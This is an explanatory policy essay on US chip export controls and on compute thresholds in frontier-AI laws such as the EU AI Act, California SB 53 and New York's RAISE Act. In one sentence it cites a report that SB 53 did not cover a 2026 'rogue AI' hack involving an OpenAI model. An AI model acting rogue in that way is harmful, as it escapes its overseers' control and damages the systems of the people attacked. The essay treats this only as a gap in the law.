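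The announcement seemed to leave a gap. The diffusion rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign branches to a different part of the regulations, and some sellers may have concluded that this requirement had lapsed too. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported questions over whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell without licences. BIS said in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had applied all along. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, data centres that might have received chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice.

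Rules on direct sales to China, however, became looser. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, then agreed that summer to grant such licences. On 8 December it announced that it would allow sales of the much faster H200, which has the same speed score as the H100 and more memory. Under the rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, BIS judges these applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, including enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users. A 25 per cent tariff would presumably apply when the chips arrive for testing, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. A licensed Chinese buyer can therefore get a chip with more than three times the score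 that required a licence in 2022.

Then, on 19 November 2026, BIS restricted renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

- A seller needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
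- "Significant" means a combined speed score above 12 million, counted across data centres that work as one.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, except for qualifying American-owned customers.

The rule regulates the chips in the data centre rather than the rental service, an approach close to the fallback that Schneider, Fist and Heim had described. The allowance of twelve million is the combined score of about 760 H100s. Running for 60 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than Google used for PaLM in 2022. That is too few to train a frontier model. Companies can more easily divide the work of answering users' questions among small, separate data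 centres, so the rule will probably restrict that work less.

The same rule formally abolished most of the diffusion rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's (2026) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Congress may go further. The House had already passed a Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a vendor's blog post. In early December *The Washington Sun* reported that lawmakers were weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill and seeking President Trump's approval.

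### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public one on many tests, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. R1 was built on V3, which DeepSeek reported training on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly $5.6 million at two dollars an hour, not counting earlier experiments or staff. The H800 was a redesigned chip that Nvidia could sell to China until the 2023 revision. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that the 2022 limits were badly drawn, as Heim had told Wiblin, but much weaker evidence about the later limits.

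Konstantin Pilz and Heim argued more broadly in *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, a RAND commentary of February 2025, that better methods let a company do more with each chip but also help companies with more chips, and that compute still determines how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve. In another RAND commentary, in May 2025, Heim argued that Chinese models were closing the gap and that America's real advantage lay in its total compute. That position is reasonable, but it makes the controls harder to test, because if a strong Chinese model doesn't count against them, their supporters need to show a shortage somewhere else.

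There is some evidence that the controls have held back Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Both companies have an interest in looser controls, so they may exaggerate. Still, Moonshot's forecast is specific, and it suggests that renting chips abroad had made up for much of what the company couldn't buy.

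Estimates of smuggling are too rough for anyone to say with much confidence how far it has weakened the controls. In a June 2025 CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median would fill 28 clusters of the size Heim had wanted to register, while the low end would fill two.

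Chinese laboratories now make the best models that anyone can download, and these are some months behind the strongest American ones. The controls haven't kept China out of advanced AI. They may have widened the gap, but nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips. The models are an imperfect guide to the controls' effect, because a developer can save compute by training on the answers of a stronger American model, a practice called distillation.

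Some critics doubt the whole approach. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares it with CoCom, the arrangement through which the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc. The article argues that the Soviet Union fell behind because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained, whereas Chinese firms improve on the banned technology they obtain. Even CoCom, which had much better conditions for cooperation, produced mistrust and violations among allies. Steinfeld (2025), in a law-journal article, accepts the American aims but argues that the controls hold back American firms in chip research and design, where they are strongest, and push China to develop its own technology.

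The last point is probably right about China's motives, though Beijing hardly needed the controls to want its own chips, since BIS had cited China's ambition to lead in AI as a reason for the 2022 rule. Making them in quantity is harder. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. When Wiblin asked why a country couldn't just build many more chips with larger, older transistors, Heim answered that such chips use more energy and give off more heat, and that chips in a cluster must sit close together to exchange data quickly. China can overcome some of these problems by spending more, so the controls on chip-making equipment may matter for longer than those on the chips.

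China can also retaliate. In September 2025 BIS tried to stop evasion by extending its blacklists to companies owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, the United States agreed to suspend its rule until 9 November 2026 in return for China suspending its controls, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes.

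## Setting compute thresholds for frontier models

Regulators need a compute threshold, or a similar cutoff, because developers release far more models than anyone could examine, and most of those models could not cause a disaster. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how many operations it will take, so officials can learn about a powerful model while there is still time for precautions.

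In June 2023 Heim told Wiblin and Harris that he liked the idea of a rule with tiers and a "knob which I can slowly turn up" as AI systems became more capable. He also asked how many actors a rule would affect and how well it would combine with other proposals, since he considered compute "somewhat of a blunt tool" that could not be sufficient on its own. He thought a rule that applied to GPT-5, then still hypothetical, would probably apply to GPT-8 as well. That is true of a compute threshold as long as each generation of models takes more operations to train than the one before.

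### What a threshold should and should not decide

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the full case a year later, arguing that training compute is the best available measure for choosing which models to examine closely but a bad one for deciding what to do about them.

Heim and Koessler reason from compute to risk in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and researchers can forecast this effect quite well. Lower loss usually brings more capability, but sometimes in jumps, and on a few tasks larger models did worse. More capable models usually pose more risk, but the risk also depends on who wants to misuse them and how well society can defend itself. Each step is less reliable than the one before, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

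Training compute is a practical basis for a threshold. A developer knows from its own plans how much a model will need, and its compute provider can check the amount from the bill. A company can train a model to do well on a particular test, but with its existing methods it can't cut training compute without making the model worse. Cost also rises with compute, so a high enough threshold excludes universities and most small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming cheap rented chips.

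Other regulators use similarly crude filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not they cause harm.

Heim and Koessler argue that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The developer might also have to protect the model against theft from the start, but should be able to relax this protection if the tests show little danger. In their view, the amount of compute should not determine which safeguards the model ultimately needs. Rules on harms that have little to do with a model's size should also apply below the threshold. For example, discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses the software, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

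### Estimating the operations

The formula given earlier for the size of a training run starts from the chips. A developer that has not yet started training can use the design of the model instead:

total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. To predict one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

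Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of one that Meta released in 2024:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This amount of compute is below the two thresholds that legislators have used most, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The developer would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach the lower threshold and 240 trillion to reach the higher one. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on the original data would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is between the two thresholds.

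Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts toward training compute. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the lower threshold. V3 therefore falls below both thresholds, though DeepSeek built R1 on it.

If a model's estimated compute is above the threshold, the next step is to test the model itself, for instance on whether it can break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler want testers to add the further training and tools that users would have, because a model that has only been through its main training run performs well below its potential. The test results then determine the safeguards. Models below the threshold aren't tested, so good tests can't make up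 for a threshold that is set too high.

In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the most advanced models were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ would cover only models trained with more compute than any then known, whose abilities were hardest to predict. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would also cover the best existing models. A threshold of 10²⁴ would be very cautious and would burden many developers of harmless models.

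### What the laws require

The table lists the main laws, including one that never took effect.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, protection of the model's weights and safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
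| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain security | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ and a training cost over $100 million | Test for safety, be able to shut the model down, undergo yearly audits | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, with extra duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish reports on new models and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
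| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Enacted; due to take effect in January 2027 |

The American order was mostly meant to gather information. It required companies to disclose the results of any safety tests but not to run them, although a company with no results to disclose would have looked irresponsible. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶, but one model had probably exceeded the lower threshold for biological models. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this lower threshold made sense, because specialised biological tools depend more on good data and need about a hundredth of the compute, so many more developers can build them.

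The EU AI Act comes closest to the filter they had in mind. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can then argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the same category, using criteria such as its number of users and the quality of its training data, and can change the threshold without a new Act.

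California's first attempt was stricter. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also covered some modified versions of large models if modifying them cost over $10 million. According to the comparison of laws in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed *SB 53*, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but attached much lighter duties to it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the drafters' concessions to the bill's opponents included dropping independent audits, excluding models below the compute threshold, and raising the revenue figure for large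 developers from $100 million to $500 million.

Illinois has since passed a frontier law too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The report supports starting with such rules because detailed ones would soon be out of date. But a good threshold doesn't help much if the duties it triggers are too narrow. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving an OpenAI model. The law's definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or injury. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, adds that no California law sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release.

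*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, independent testing during training, and a power to order a shutdown in an emergency. Because the standards would apply to every company, they would depend less on a compute threshold than California's SB 53 does.

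### How better algorithms weaken a fixed line

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, they measured how fast the best models improve, then used data on the models' training compute to separate the effect of more compute from that of better software. The next table applies a sixfold gain each year to a capability that initially takes 10²⁶ operations to reach. The costs start from Heim and Koessler's $70 million and ignore any fall in chip prices.

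| Years later | Operations needed | Cost of compute | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $70 million | Both, if slightly above 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $12 million | 10²⁵ only |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $1.9 million | Neither |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $320,000 | Neither |

If the compute needed to train a model with a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would drop from the American threshold to the European one, 10²⁵ FLOP, in about 15 months. After three years, 1,000 A100s could train such a model in about six weeks. The sixfold rate is an average, and nobody knows whether it applies equally to every capability or will last three years. But even at a threefold rate, the compute needed would fall below 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two years.

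Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why greater efficiency doesn't simply give everyone advanced AI. It has an "access effect", because more people can afford to train a model of a given quality, and a "performance effect", because everyone gets a better model for the same money. Suppose one company can afford 10²⁴ operations and another 10²⁶. After a sixfold gain in efficiency, they can train models that used to take 6 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The small company can now train models it couldn't before, but the large one still has a hundred times the compute and will probably reach new capabilities first.

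The lead may not protect anyone if the older capability is already dangerous. A small group could help terrorists make a virus without having the best model in the world. Pilz and colleagues therefore want the largest developers to look for dangers early and share what they find, so that governments can prepare defences before others catch up. Heim was counting on a similar delay in 2023. He told Wiblin that a rise from 89 to 90 per cent on some measure might make a large practical difference, and that defenders with the best systems could use it.

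These two effects are reasons to move a threshold in opposite directions. Regulators can raise it as the largest runs grow if they want to find new dangers, which also exempts the growing number of small developers who can afford last year's models. But they have to lower it to keep track of a known danger, and after a few years it would cover too many developers to supervise. Heim and Koessler accept that the right direction isn't obvious and want regulators to keep adjusting the threshold. The Commission can do so fairly easily, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

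### Anthropic's figures and what they mean for the thresholds

Until late 2026, a defender of compute thresholds could still assume that the best new models would take well over 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, then disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent progress, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the size of Anthropic's training runs.

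*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, relays a clarification that the figure includes training after the main run. SB 53 also counts that training, so most of the Claude models of 2026 fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though they were among the best in the world. Anthropic itself is still covered if it has trained at least one model above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, thinks its strongest models probably exceed it. The EU threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of the 2026 Claude models.

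The same overestimates may have affected the sixfold figure. If outsiders overestimated the compute used by recent models more than that used by older ones, they attributed to compute some of the improvement that came from software. Efficiency would then be rising faster than sixfold a year.

The post on LessWrong drew the gloomier conclusion that unmonitored groups of chips may soon be big enough to train dangerous models, or already are. This is a serious problem for any international agreement that monitors only the largest data centres. However, a small final training run doesn't mean a small company could have done the same work. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers also need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A count of one model's training operations doesn't include those experiments.

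American politicians are now arguing about where to set the threshold. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that this is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models and could burden smaller companies. Kaplan's figures suggest that most recent Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss them. Sacks's point about cost is stronger, because many start-ups can now afford a run of 10²⁵ operations. A law could address this by exempting small companies from the more expensive duties, as SB 53 does.

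### Compute spent after the main training run

Most research linking compute to capability concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model by other means, such as reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever worked. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the compute used in pretraining, because in 2024 the later stages usually added about 1 per cent. Many companies also modify the same model, and each would have had to count again if the later stages were included.

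Proponents of compute thresholds knew that the stages after pretraining mattered more than their share of compute suggested. Improvements made in those stages could be worth five to twenty times as much pretraining, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might perform like an unimproved one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶. Proponents replied that larger models benefit too, so models' ranking changes little, and that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to be safe.

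Counting only pretraining looks like a mistake now that reinforcement learning has become a major stage of training, because a developer could move compute there without it being counted. Reinforcement learning takes about two operations per parameter to generate each token and six more to train on it. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would pass the EU threshold after about seven trillion tokens of reinforcement learning. The EU and California both include training stages after pretraining in the total.

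Neither counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model of that size needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons through a hard problem for 100,000 tokens, it uses a hundred times as many operations and often gets a better answer. A training threshold can't detect this because the training total stays the same. Compute providers might notice someone doing it on a large scale, which is one reason to check their customers as well as count training operations.

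### Other ways to draw the line

An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Capabilities indicate danger much more directly than compute does, but officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and a weak result may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities. Heim and Koessler would use compute to select which models need scrutiny, then test those models' capabilities. They also considered "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations using methods six times as efficient as those of the reference year would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶. This would correct for the trend in the table above, but regulators would need to know how efficient each developer's secret methods were.

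Thresholds could also be based on loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A lower loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a loss threshold avoids the main weakness of counting operations. Kaplan welcomed the idea, but warned that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Verifying a model's loss also requires more cooperation from the developer than checking a bill for chips.

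Legislators can also set thresholds for the company instead of the model. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue test. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, listed 10²⁶ operations alongside more than $500 million a year in AI research spending and more than 500 employees working on AI, among other signs of size, and added a separate test of capability. Research spending is the most promising measure because it includes the cost of failed experiments and of the staff who find better algorithms. Revenue works less well because a start-up with rich investors can build a powerful model before it sells anything. Counting employees makes less sense as AI does more of the research.

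A spending test would keep Anthropic and OpenAI under supervision however efficient their training became. It would miss a small group that copied their methods cheaply, though a low compute threshold might catch such a group for a year or two. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, recommends that governments be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. Heim and Koessler reached much the same position. They defended compute as the best first filter "currently", but expected it to need supplementing with other measures as its link to risk weakened.
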